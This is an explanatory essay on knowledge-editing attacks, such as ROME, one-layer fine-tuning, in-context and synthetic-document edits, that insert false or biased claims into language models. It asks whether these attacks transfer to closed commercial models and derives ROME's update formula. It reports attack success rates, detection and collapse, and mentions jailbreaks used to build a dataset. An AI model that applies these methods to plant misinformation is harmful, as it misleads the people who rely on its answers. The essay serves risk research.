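# Can editing attacks on open-weight language models reach closed commercial models?

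## Editing attacks and the objection that closed models are out of reach

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and continues it one short piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Training stores facts across large grids of these weights, so no single number holds the capital of France. According to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), storing knowledge this way makes recall robust but leaves the model with outdated information when the world changes.

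Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models, run them, alter them and share the altered copies. These are usually called open-weight models, and they include Meta's Llama models and many from the French company Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one that people can use only through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or by similar means. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed in this sense, because customers can send and receive text but can't access the weights.

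Developers often change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Knowledge editing tries to change what the model states about one fact and leave everything else alone. According to *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the dangers of editing, full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples and can change every weight. ROME, a well-known editing method, needs one example and changes a single grid of weights in one layer, at most 1% of the model. The edited copy runs as fast as the original, so users can't detect the edit from its speed.

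### From a fact to an attack

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Vaccines (subject) contain (relation) antigens (object). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and swaps the object. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, write this as e = (s, r, o, o*), where o is the old object and o* the new one. Their example is

(vaccines, contain, antigens → microchips).

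If the edit works, someone who asks the edited model what vaccines contain will get the answer "microchips".

The same paper introduced the term "editing attack" for knowledge editing that puts false or biased content into a model. A biased edit has the same form, except that the old object is "unknown". In one example, the subject is someone who does poorly in maths, the relation is gender, and the edit replaces "unknown" with "female". Chen and colleagues tried such edits on five small open-weight models and found that many worked.

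They score an edit in three ways. Efficacy is how often the model gives the inserted answer to the plain question, "What do vaccines contain?" Generalization is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Portability covers questions that use another name for the subject or require a further step of reasoning from the fact, so here the test question asks about immunizations. An attacker also wants unrelated answers to stay the same, because people will soon stop using a model that suddenly gets everything wrong. Researchers call this specificity or locality.

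There are several families of editing method, and they need very different things from the person using them.

- Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, find the layers that hold a fact and rewrite weights there.
- Meta-learning methods, such as MEND and MALMEN, train a second network whose output is the weight change to apply.
- Memory-based methods keep new facts in a separate store. In SERAC, which *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) takes as its example, a classifier checks whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and if so a different model answers it.
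- In-context editing puts the new "fact" into the text that the model reads and leaves the weights alone.
- Plain fine-tuning can also serve as an editing method. Chen and colleagues restricted it to one layer and stopped it early, to limit the damage to other knowledge.

Papers classify editing methods differently. Youssef and colleagues, for instance, count an in-context method named IKE as memory-based editing. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for malicious edits, uses a coarser division that is more useful here, separating methods that change the model's parameters from methods that do not. Running ROME requires access to the weights, whereas in-context editing only requires typing a prompt.

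### The objection

Youssef and colleagues argue that editing poses serious safety risks. They consider three objections, one of which is that few people use publicly available models. According to this objection, most lay users rely on proprietary systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers have "complete control" over the training procedure and data, so a malicious edit to a downloaded copy of Llama poses very little risk to most people.

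This is a good objection, and its claim about lay users has held up. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief of December 3, 2026 relaying Bloomberg's reporting. But people also use language models inside products that other companies build, and open-weight models' share of that use has grown quickly. MIT Sloan's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* (2026) reported in February that closed models took nearly 80% of the tokens (word-sized units of text) on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. In a later OpenRouter snapshot from the investor Tunguz, open-weight models had 69.1% of the volume. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a similar service, put open-weight models at 29% of tokens in June 2026, up from 11%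 in April, though they accounted for under 4% of spending.

None of these figures counts people. One automated job can use more tokens than thousands of conversations, and developers who route traffic through a gateway may differ from those who buy directly from OpenAI or Google. Still, the figures show that "most people use closed models" is a safer claim about people who open a chatbot than about people who use a shop's help desk or a writing tool and probably don't know which model is behind it.

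The claim about complete control is weaker, because providers choose which text to train on but don't fully control what it contains. Training sets run to trillions of tokens, according to MIT Sloan, and no company writes or reads that much text itself.

### Two replies, and what they give up

Youssef and colleagues answer the objection in two ways. They point out that some people, such as journalists and organisations with private data, prefer to run models on their own machines because this keeps the data in-house. These users may pass on a compromised model's output without checking it, and a journalist can have millions of readers.

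This reply is plausible, but it concedes most of the objection. The edited model is still an open-weight model, and nobody has altered an answer from ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user could be harmed only by reading an article that someone else wrote with a different system. The harm also depends on the journalist having downloaded the edited copy instead of the original. Youssef and colleagues describe how that could happen. An attacker publishes a model that is better at summarising news but contains a hidden edit, and the site that hosts it does not verify how the publisher made it. They offer this scenario as an illustration and report no such case.

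Their other reply is that employees of a provider may have access to the weights. They cite BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, in which ByteDance, TikTok's owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model and said that its commercial models were unaffected. This reply answers the objection directly, because the target is the closed model itself. But much of the paper's case rests on editing being inexpensive, easy to obtain and possible for people with little technical skill, so that anyone who downloads a model could be an attacker. Those properties matter much less if the attacker has to be one of the few people a large company trusts with its weights, since such a person could do harm in many other ways.

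Youssef and colleagues then rate four groups of people by how exposed they are.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Organisations that train models from scratch | Low | High | High |
| Fine-tuners | People who adapt existing models to a field | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users | People who run open-weight models locally or through an API | Medium | High | Medium |
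| Indirect users | People who meet model output in articles, posts or software | High | High | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, each with a short rationale but no counts or measurements to support it. "Likelihood of attack" is high in every row, so that column does not distinguish the groups. The more serious problem is that Youssef and colleagues define direct users as people who prefer open-weight models to proprietary ones. The table therefore includes people who type questions into ChatGPT, the people the objection is about, only as indirect users who read what others have generated.

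The row for creators lists a high impact because many people depend on a creator's models. The paper's example is that a malicious modification of Llama 3 would affect millions of users. Those users are at risk only if they, or the companies they rely on, adopt the altered version, because an attacker who edits a copy of Llama 3 doesn't change Meta's original.

### What "transfer" could mean

Whether editing attacks transfer to closed models is really several questions, because different things could carry over.

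An attacker might try to transfer the weight change itself. ROME computes a set of numbers to add to one weight matrix in one model, and in principle someone could add the same numbers to another model. An outsider can't do this to a closed model because they can't change its weights. Even an insider would need the numbers to have the same effect in a model with different weights and quite possibly matrices of a different size.

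Alternatively, an engineer with the right access could reuse only the method, running ROME on a closed model to compute a new edit for it. Whether this works depends on who has access, and on whether a procedure that researchers developed on small models still works on much larger ones with a different internal layout.

The text of an in-context edit is far easier to transfer. Anyone can take the text that makes an open-weight model answer "microchips" and paste it into a closed chatbot. Mao and colleagues did roughly this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using invented answers to general-knowledge questions. With IKE, GPT-4 gave the inserted fact 93% of the time, but it reached the matching final answer in only 29% of questions that took several steps of reasoning. Every method in the closed-model tests worked through the prompt and left the weights unchanged, although the abstract's phrase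 about malicious knowledge editing on "both open-source and closed-source LLMs" could suggest that someone had rewritten GPT-4's weights. The closed-model group also included a third model, DeepSeek-R1, which is not closed because its developer publishes the weights.

Finally, the training data could carry over. If training on documents that present a false claim as true teaches the claim to an open-weight model, the same documents might teach it to a closed one. The attacker does not need to know anything about the closed model's weights, because training computes a new weight change for each model. But the provider must train on those documents, either as a service to a customer or because they ended up in its own data.

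So proving that weight changes do not carry over would not rule out the other three possibilities, and a successful prompt on GPT-4 is not evidence that anyone can edit GPT-4's weights.

### Levels of access and their reach

Research on attacks has tended to assume that the attacker either has the model's weights or can only send it text. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) that real services fall between these extremes. At the time, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4, connect it to other software and give it documents to search. The table below sorts access by what a person can change and gives the reach of each level, meaning whose answers the change affects.

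| Level of access | What the person can change | Whose weights change | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words of a conversation | Nobody's | The person in that conversation |
| Prompt and memory | Standing instructions, saved notes, or documents that the model reads before it answers | Nobody's | One user for personal memory; all users of a product for shared instructions or documents |
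| Fine-tuning by uploaded data | The examples on which the provider trains a customer's version | The customer's version only | Everyone who uses that version |
| Hosting of custom weights | Every weight of a model that the customer supplies | The customer's own model | Everyone who uses the customer's product |
| Write access to the provider's weights | The weights behind the public service | The provider's | Everyone who uses that model |

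An ordinary business that builds on someone else's model has prompt and memory access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on how to investigate AI failures, lists what such a business holds: the prompts in force, the document stores that the model searches, the logs, and the records of the model's tool use. The business does not hold the weights or the training data. The list is meant for investigators, but a dishonest employee of the business could alter the prompts and document stores on it.

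When customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples, the provider does the training. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of parameters instead of the whole model, and the customer then deploys the result. In the comparison by Youssef and colleagues, this technique adds about 1% to the model's parameters and changes none of the original ones. Other customers therefore get the same answers as before.

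OpenAI is phasing out this level of access. It closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, its remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Google still lets customers fine-tune a closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and explains how in *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

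Cloud services that host custom weights give customers complete write access to open-weight models, but not to the closed models that the objection is about. A customer can edit a model by any method and then have a large cloud company serve it. Amazon's cloud business offers this, and AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* gives the conditions. The model must belong to one of the listed families, which include Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS (OpenAI's open-weight models), and a text model's weights must total less than 200 gigabytes. Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT are not on the list, and customers don't have those weights to upload anyway.

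Only the level of access in the last row of the table lets someone change a closed model for everyone who uses it, and it is the only level that no provider sells. Training data does not fit into these levels. Someone who publishes a false claim on a website has no access to any model, but if a provider later trains on that page and the model learns the claim, it reaches as many users as an edit made by an engineer with direct access to the weights. Unlike the engineer, the person who published the claim cannot control what the model learns.

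### Reading is not writing

Much of the literature sorts access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but researchers draw the lines in different places. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count fine-tuning as white-box access. They also allow it under "de facto white-box" access, where an auditor can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, along with viewing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. In *AI Forensics*, grey-box means having the prompts and the logs. A claim that an attack works with "grey-box access" could therefore mean that the attacker can fine-tune the model, or only that the attacker has the prompts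 and logs.

These labels are reasonable for studying how much an auditor or investigator can find out about a model, where fine-tuning is another tool for revealing hidden abilities. For an editing attack, the relevant distinction is between reading a model's internal values and changing them. Someone who can read every value as the model runs, but cannot alter any of them, cannot use that access to change the answers users receive.

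An attacker who can read a model's weights but not change them can still do damage by exposing information. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) considers an attacker who has a model's weights from before and after an edit, knows which editing method the owner used, and tries to work out which fact the owner changed. This could reveal, for instance, something that the owner wanted the model to forget. A thief who copies a closed model's weights also can't change the original. The thief can run ROME on the stolen copy, but the provider's customers will notice no difference because their questions still go to the original.

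Commercial providers routinely let customers upload fine-tuning data, which changes the weights of a tuned version of the model without the customer seeing them. Charnock and colleagues note that providers can offer even deeper access through an API while keeping the parameters on their own servers.

ROME has to look inside the model to find the layer that holds the fact and compute the new weights, and then it has to write those weights into the model. A fine-tuning customer can do neither directly. She can choose the examples, but the provider's training process determines which weights change and by how much, so she has to train a closed model to answer "microchips".

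## What the experiments on open-weight models showed

Most experiments on editing attacks have used small models. Chen and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights each: Meta's Llama3-8b, two versions of Mistral-7b, Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b. All five had gone through safety training. The experiments ran on eight graphics cards.

Chen and colleagues generated the false claims with ChatGPT-3.5, using jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). People then picked out the items that were misleading, with help from GPT-4 and Claude, and GPT-4 wrote the test questions. The dataset, EditAttack, has 868 commonsense falsehoods ("boiled garlic water cures COVID-19"), 100 specialist ones from five sciences ("osteoblasts impede myelination") and 127 biased statements. The experiments used 100 of the commonsense falsehoods and all the specialist and biased statements.

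The researchers inserted each claim by ROME, by fine-tuning one layer, or by in-context editing. In-context editing here meant stating the falsehood in the prompt without worked examples. The models were told to answer in a word or short phrase, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer matched the inserted one. The table gives efficacy in per cent, first for commonsense falsehoods and then for specialist ones.

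| Model | ROME | One-layer fine-tuning | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 / 52 | 88 / 67 | 76 / 60 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7b | 85 / 83 | 29 / 42 | 99 / 100 |
| Mistral-v0.2-7b | 73 / 58 | 35 / 16 | 95 / 88 |
| Alpaca-7b | 45 / 53 | 78 / 68 | 94 / 96 |
| Vicuna-7b | 75 / 80 | 71 / 60 | 97 / 99 |

Before any edit, Llama3-8b gave the false answer to 1% of the commonsense questions and 2% of the specialist ones. After editing with ROME, those rates rose to 90% and 52%, so the edits caused nearly all of the false answers.

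Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense falsehoods are easier to insert. This is only roughly true for the direct question, where specialist claims did better in six of the fifteen combinations of model and method. The difference is much clearer for portability, where specialist claims did worse in all fifteen. ROME's portability on Llama3-8b was 72% for commonsense claims and 29% for specialist ones. For example, a model edited to state that osteoblasts impede myelination often did not give the same answer when the question used "bone-forming cells" instead.

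In-context editing had the highest efficacy on every model except Llama3-8b, for both kinds of falsehood. It is also the only one of the three methods that doesn't require access to the weights, which makes it relevant to closed models. But the comparison overstates its effectiveness, because the false statement appears in the prompt just before the question, so the test partly measures whether the model repeats text it was just given. The edit also lasts only as long as the statement stays in the prompt.

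The ranking also changes with the test. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, ROME inserted single facts more often than the in-context method IKE on all three main open-weight models (99% against 60% on Llama3-8B, 87% against 78% on Mistral-7B and 99% against 87% on Qwen2.5-7B). Mao and colleagues write that in-context methods consistently do better, but this claim holds only if WISE, which scored 99% or more, counts as in-context. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, class WISE as a method that adds parameters to the model, which a user cannot do through a prompt.

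Testing with one-word answers probably makes all of these edits look more reliable than they would be in a chatbot. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a test set, QAEdit, on which edits became less reliable when the questions were natural and the answers free-form. When Ren and colleagues let the models write freely and had a larger model judge the meaning of the answers, all the methods that change parameters scored well below the near-perfect results in earlier papers.

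### One biased sentence and unrelated questions

All three methods could also insert a biased statement. After editing with ROME, the five models gave the inserted gender-biased answer 88% to 96% of the time, although some had often given it before editing (Alpaca-7b did so in 76% of cases). With in-context editing, four models gave it at least 96% of the time, and Llama3-8b gave it 64% of the time.

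Chen and colleagues then tested whether one such sentence would affect answers about other things. They inserted five biased sentences of each type, one at a time, and averaged the results on BBQ, a fairness test. In a typical question, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the model has to give the gender of the secretary. The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown".

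Before editing, Llama3-8b gave biased answers to 29.6% of questions about race. Editing in one sentence biased about race raised this to 60.7% with ROME and 85.2% with fine-tuning. The sentence did not mention gender, but biased answers to questions about gender also rose, from 63.8% to 89.6% with ROME and 88.0% with fine-tuning. With in-context editing, the rates barely changed, at 29.6% for race and 64.0% for gender.

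The paper calls the effect of the weight edits "catastrophic", which is stronger than the measure supports. The scoring prompt counts any definite answer as biased, even one that goes against the stereotype. The edits replaced "unknown" with the name of a group, so ROME and fine-tuning may have taught the model to stop saying "unknown", which is a different fault from general prejudice.

On either reading, this harm appeared after the weights were changed. Someone who can only give a closed model text may get it to repeat a claim, but these results give little reason to expect that one biased sentence in the prompt would also change its answers to unrelated questions.

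### Whether anyone would notice

Chen and colleagues also tested how a single edit affected general ability. Llama3-8b scored 62.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, before editing and 61.1% after ROME inserted misinformation. Its scores on a second knowledge test and two reasoning tests changed by less than a point. Scores were similar after edits that corrected a real mistake, and the researchers conclude that editing attacks are very stealthy.

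Mao and colleagues report the same pattern, but three of their nine rows for Llama3-8B can't count as a second confirmation. Those rows, which cover bias edits, match Chen and colleagues' figures to the last digit, including the standard deviations.

The tests show that one edit leaves the model's broad abilities intact. They don't show that the edit is stealthy, because one changed fact would hardly affect scores on a benchmark made of questions about other things. The jump in the race score from 29.6% to 60.7% would be obvious to anyone who ran a fairness test before and after the edit. Mao and colleagues also checked locality, meaning whether unrelated answers stayed the same. After ROME edits, only 42% did on Llama3-8B, 50% on Mistral-7B and 41% on Qwen2.5-7B. So the edits did leave traces, but to find them a tester would have to ask the right questions and know how the original model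 answered.

Edits might also be detectable. Mao and colleagues trained a small classifier that recognised ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy in GPT2-XL, a small, old model. The classifier had to be trained on each editing method and did poorly on others.

### From a stated fact to a reasoned answer

People often ask questions that depend on a fact without naming it. Mao and colleagues built their benchmark, EditRisk-Bench, around such questions. It combines four existing datasets into nearly 6,900 items on false facts, bias and unsafe behaviour, and most of the false-fact items take two to four steps of reasoning. If an edit makes a model place a company's headquarters in another country, a two-step question might ask who governs the country where the company is based.

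Weight edits rarely led models to the matching final answer on multi-step questions. After a ROME edit, Llama3-8B recalled the inserted fact every time but reached the matching answer on only 21% of these questions, up from 16% before the edit. Qwen2.5-7B recalled the fact 99% of the time and reached the matching answer on 18%. Even these low scores overstate performance, because each question came in several wordings and one correct answer was enough. IKE did better, with 30% on Llama3-8B and 46% on Qwen2.5-7B, presumably because the new fact was in the prompt when the model answered.

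Edits that reflected real changes in the world generalized better than invented ones. On Llama3-8B, ROME's multi-step score was 46% for such updates. Mao and colleagues infer that plausible claims are easier to edit into models, though they allow that the models may already have contained some of the new facts. If the inference is right, an attacker would have more success with a plausible false claim than with an implausible one, such as that vaccines contain microchips.

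Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this can undo an edit. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model of this kind. A single ROME edit worked 36% of the time, compared with 43% for AlphaEdit, a newer locate-then-edit method, and 85% for SCR, a simple system that looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt. In the cases they examined, an edit could make the model produce the right next word, but its reasoning then returned to the old fact. Sometimes the model made up an explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one.

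Reasoning does not undo every kind of edit, however. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted six false claims into Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat the claim as true. The false beliefs persisted even when the model reasoned for up to 30 steps before answering.

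### Larger models and models built differently

In their preprint, Chen and colleagues list the small size of their models as a limitation, attribute it to a shortage of computing power, and promise to test Llama3-70b. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 includes only the same five models.

Slocum and colleagues went further and tested whether a model would act on a false claim as well as repeat it. They did most of their work on Llama 3.3 70B, with 24 false claims that ranged from a golfer's career decision to a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. For example, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and should stick to that figure when another model disputes it.

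AlphaEdit failed these tests, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompting got the model to use the claims in its work, but the model often dropped them when challenged. After synthetic document fine-tuning, with 40,000 generated documents for each claim and as many ordinary web pages, the model usually used the claims and kept them when challenged, except where a claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. AlphaEdit's failure on a model with 70 billion weights doesn't show that size protects a model, because these tests are much harder to pass than a question like "What do vaccines contain?" and because the researchers had to cut claims several paragraphs long into single sentences for AlphaEdit.

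Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, give a reason to think that size offers little protection. Earlier papers had treated fine-tuning as a poor way to edit, because later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues found that in those experiments the model was trained on one fact until it had memorised it and then moved to the next, whereas ordinary training goes through the whole set repeatedly. When they trained in the ordinary way, the success rate of one fine-tuning method on 1,000 facts rose from 75% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 41% to 100% on Mistral-7B. Updating on small batches of facts, instead of one at a time, also did less damage to the models' other abilities.

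The final method, LocFT-BF, trains one chosen part of the model. It worked on Qwen2.5-72B, and its reported performance was stable across models with 7 to 72 billion weights. In the experiments, training almost any part of any layer could insert the facts, but the choice affected the model's answers to reworded questions and its general ability. The best layer was 22 in Llama-3-8B but 6 in Qwen2.5-7B. Someone editing an unfamiliar model would therefore need to experiment to limit the damage, but would not have to find where a fact is stored.

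Architecture is a more definite obstacle. Many large models now use mixture-of-experts layers, each containing many small networks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods designed for ordinary models are hard to apply to these. Updating every expert multiplies the computation, by 128 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Updating only one may do little, because the layer blends the outputs of several. A changed output in one layer can also lead the routers in later layers to pick different experts.

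They measured this last effect as the overlap between the experts chosen before and after 1,000 edits. With plain fine-tuning, the overlap was only 24% to 31%. Their method kept it between 87% and 90% by restricting each expert's update to directions that leave its output on a set of reference inputs unchanged. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method inserted 99% of the facts, and 94% survived rewording. On GPT-OSS-20B, it inserted 96%, but only 44% survived rewording, 14 points below plain fine-tuning. A better method seems able to remove most of the obstacle.

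### Collapse after many edits

One edit rarely ruins a model, but a long series can. Ren and colleagues found that ten ROME edits lowered the small DeepSeek reasoning model's average accuracy on mathematics tests by about 3 points, and 100 edits brought it almost to zero. With MEND, a meta-learning method, ten edits brought it almost to zero.

Their explanation starts from the values inside a layer, which vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction k they compare the shift that an edit causes with the normal size of the signal:

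R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

Here c_k is the shift along that direction, and σ_k/√n is the typical size of the values there across n sample inputs. If R_k is above 1, the shift is larger than the normal signal. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, σ ranges from about 4,900 down to 0.00004, so the same shift can be negligible in one direction and enormous in another. If successive edits all shift the values the same way, R_k grows in proportion to the number of edits.

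The measurements fit this account for ROME and MEMIT. Their success rates fell as R_k rose, with rank correlations of −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's success rate had no significant relationship with R_k. Ren and colleagues call their theory a hypothesis that could turn out false.

*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes ROME's collapse to occasional updates about ten times the normal size. A corrected version called r-ROME is meant to prevent this. Another repair, AlphaEdit, projects each update onto directions that should not disturb knowledge the model is supposed to keep, as *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* describes it. In Ren and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit preserved mathematical ability through 100 edits, but the edits did not carry over well to related questions. After a full series of edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer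 to 69% of direct questions but passed only 9% of the portability tests.

*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) adds a further correction, SPHERE, to AlphaEdit and reports average gains of 24% in efficacy and 16% in generalization over the best earlier method. The experiments on Qwen2.5-7B stopped at 5,000 edits because, beyond that, every method left the model worse than it was before editing. Yang and colleagues report 100,000 edits with LocFT-BF without loss of general ability.

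Collapse is mainly a problem for people who want to keep a model up to date by editing it. An attacker may need to insert only one or a few false claims, and would finish long before most of these limits mattered.

### What the results suggest about closed models

Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose how many weights they have, and the largest model whose weights these researchers changed has 72 billion. Up to that size, fine-tuning has inserted facts into larger models as well as smaller ones, so someone with write access to a still larger model could probably do the same. Training on many documents looks more promising than a single ROME edit, especially if the model reasons before it answers. The exact success rates can't be assumed to hold for larger models, because they differ widely even among models of the same size. With the same fine-tuning method, Chen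 and colleagues got 29% on Mistral-v0.1-7b and 78% on Alpaca-7b.

None of these studies edited a closed model's weights, and no published study appears to have done so with ROME or a similar method. The closest is Gu and colleagues' work on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

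## Why a weight edit belongs to the model it was computed on

An attacker who cannot change a closed model might hope to compute an edit on Llama and transfer the numbers to the closed model. Whether this could work depends on what the numbers refer to, which the formula behind ROME makes fairly clear.

### How ROME computes an edit

A GPT-style model processes text in a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer adds to. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP adds the rest, handling each token separately. One matrix in the MLP expands the hidden state into a longer list, a simple function suppresses some of the entries, and another matrix, W, turns the result back into a list of the original length. ROME changes W in one middle layer.

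Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) chose this target in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* after an experiment on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. When they then restored hidden states one at a time, restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLPs, so they hypothesised that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about the subject.

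On this view, W stores information as pairs of keys and values. The input k is a key, the model's internal representation of the subject, and the output v = Wk is a value, the information the model retrieves about that subject. To make a model answer that vaccines contain microchips, an editor needs a new pair, k* and v*.

The key k* represents the subject, "vaccines". To compute it, the editor runs short texts ending in that word through the model and averages the inputs to W at the word's last token. The texts put random words before "vaccines" so that the key doesn't depend on one context.

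The value v* is a vector that represents the new fact. To find it, the editor searches for a vector that makes the model answer "microchips" when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. The search uses gradients, which show how each number in the vector affects the probability of the answer. It also penalises changes in how the model completes a sentence about what the subject is, so that the model still describes vaccines as a kind of medicine.

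W then has to turn k* into v* and disturb other facts as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the store and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that W is the best least-squares solution to WK ≈ V, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. (The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error under the condition W′k* = v*. Adding that condition with a vector of multipliers Λ gives

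W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

Subtracting the old equation from the new one, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The condition W′k* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the model's current value. The denominator is a single number that scales the shift to the right size. The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ controls which inputs cause the shift. C records how strongly ordinary keys use each direction, and its inverse steers the edit away from the directions they use most. Nobody has a list of every key in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that the model produced when run on Wikipedia text.

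To compute the edit, someone has to read several things from the target model:

- the activations (the numbers inside the model as it runs) that give k*, and W or its output for that key
- the gradients that lead to v*, which also require replacing a layer's output during a run
- a large sample of keys from ordinary text, to estimate C.

To install it, they have to write the new W. On GPT-2 XL the whole procedure took about two seconds.

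### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The subject's key is k* = (1, 0), so the model's present output is also (1, 0). The editor wants v* = (0, 1). Then v* − Wk* is (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the change to W, written row by row, is

Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = [[−1, 0], [1, 0]].

The edited matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. It still turns (0, 1) into (0, 1), so the edit doesn't change a fact stored at that key.

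If an attacker adds the same Δ to an unrelated model whose W is also the identity but which stores vaccines at the key (0, 1), the answer about vaccines stays the same, because multiplying Δ by (0, 1) gives (0, 0). The edit instead damages whatever fact this model stores at (1, 0), perhaps the capital of France, because that key now produces (0, 1) rather than (1, 0).

A close relative of the original model might represent vaccines as (0.9, 0.1). The edit changes its output from (0.9, 0.1) to (0, 1), so the edit still works.

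The same calculation applies at any size. If the second model has the matrix W₂ and keeps the subject at k₂, its output after the edit is

(W₂ + Δ)k₂ = W₂k₂ + r(v* − Wk*), where r = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk₂ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The number r is the share of the intended shift that the second model receives. It is 1 in the original model, 0 in the unrelated one and 0.9 in the related one. The edit needs a high r to work in the second model, but a high r is not enough, because that model's later layers must also map the shifted output to "microchips", and they were trained with a different store.

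### Why separately trained models don't line up

Often the addition isn't even possible, because W has one row for each number in the hidden state, and models differ in how many they use. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,600 for GPT-2 XL, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. A matrix with 4,096 rows can't be added to one with 8,192. Models also differ in their number of layers, and Meng and colleagues found that the layers with the strongest effect on factual recall vary from one model to another.

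An edit can fail on another model even when the matrices have the same shapes. Training starts from random numbers, and nothing in it rewards a model for representing vaccines in the same units as another model. Two models can use different units and still give identical answers. If we renumber the units inside one model's MLP and reorder the matrices on either side to match, every answer stays the same, but an edit computed before the renumbering now changes the wrong columns of W. In the two-number example, swapping the units moves the subject from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the original edit fails.

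Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, analyzed a general version of this for attacks that add a vector to a model's internal representation. They compared two networks that compute the same function, but with the second's representation randomly rotated relative to the first's. An attack computed on the first network is as likely to push the second the wrong way as the right way. Its average strength falls to about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions, or about 1.2% at 4,096 dimensions. A ROME edit should be even harder to transfer, since both its key and its value have to match.

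Experiments matter more here because real networks are not random rotations of each other. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random starting points. Changes to the input images fooled the other networks about as often as the one they were designed for, or slightly less. Changes to internal layers mostly failed on the other networks, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the networks may not have diverged much.

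The next experiment used language models of the same width. Eighty vectors, which don't have to correspond to any words, were optimised so that putting them in front of a request would make a model answer harmful questions. They mostly had no effect on other models. The exceptions were models whose representations already lined up closely.

An editing procedure is much easier to reuse on another model than the weight changes it produces. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, which has a different architecture from GPT, by choosing suitable matrices in Mamba and computing new edits for them. But this requires full access to the new model.

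### Models with a common ancestor

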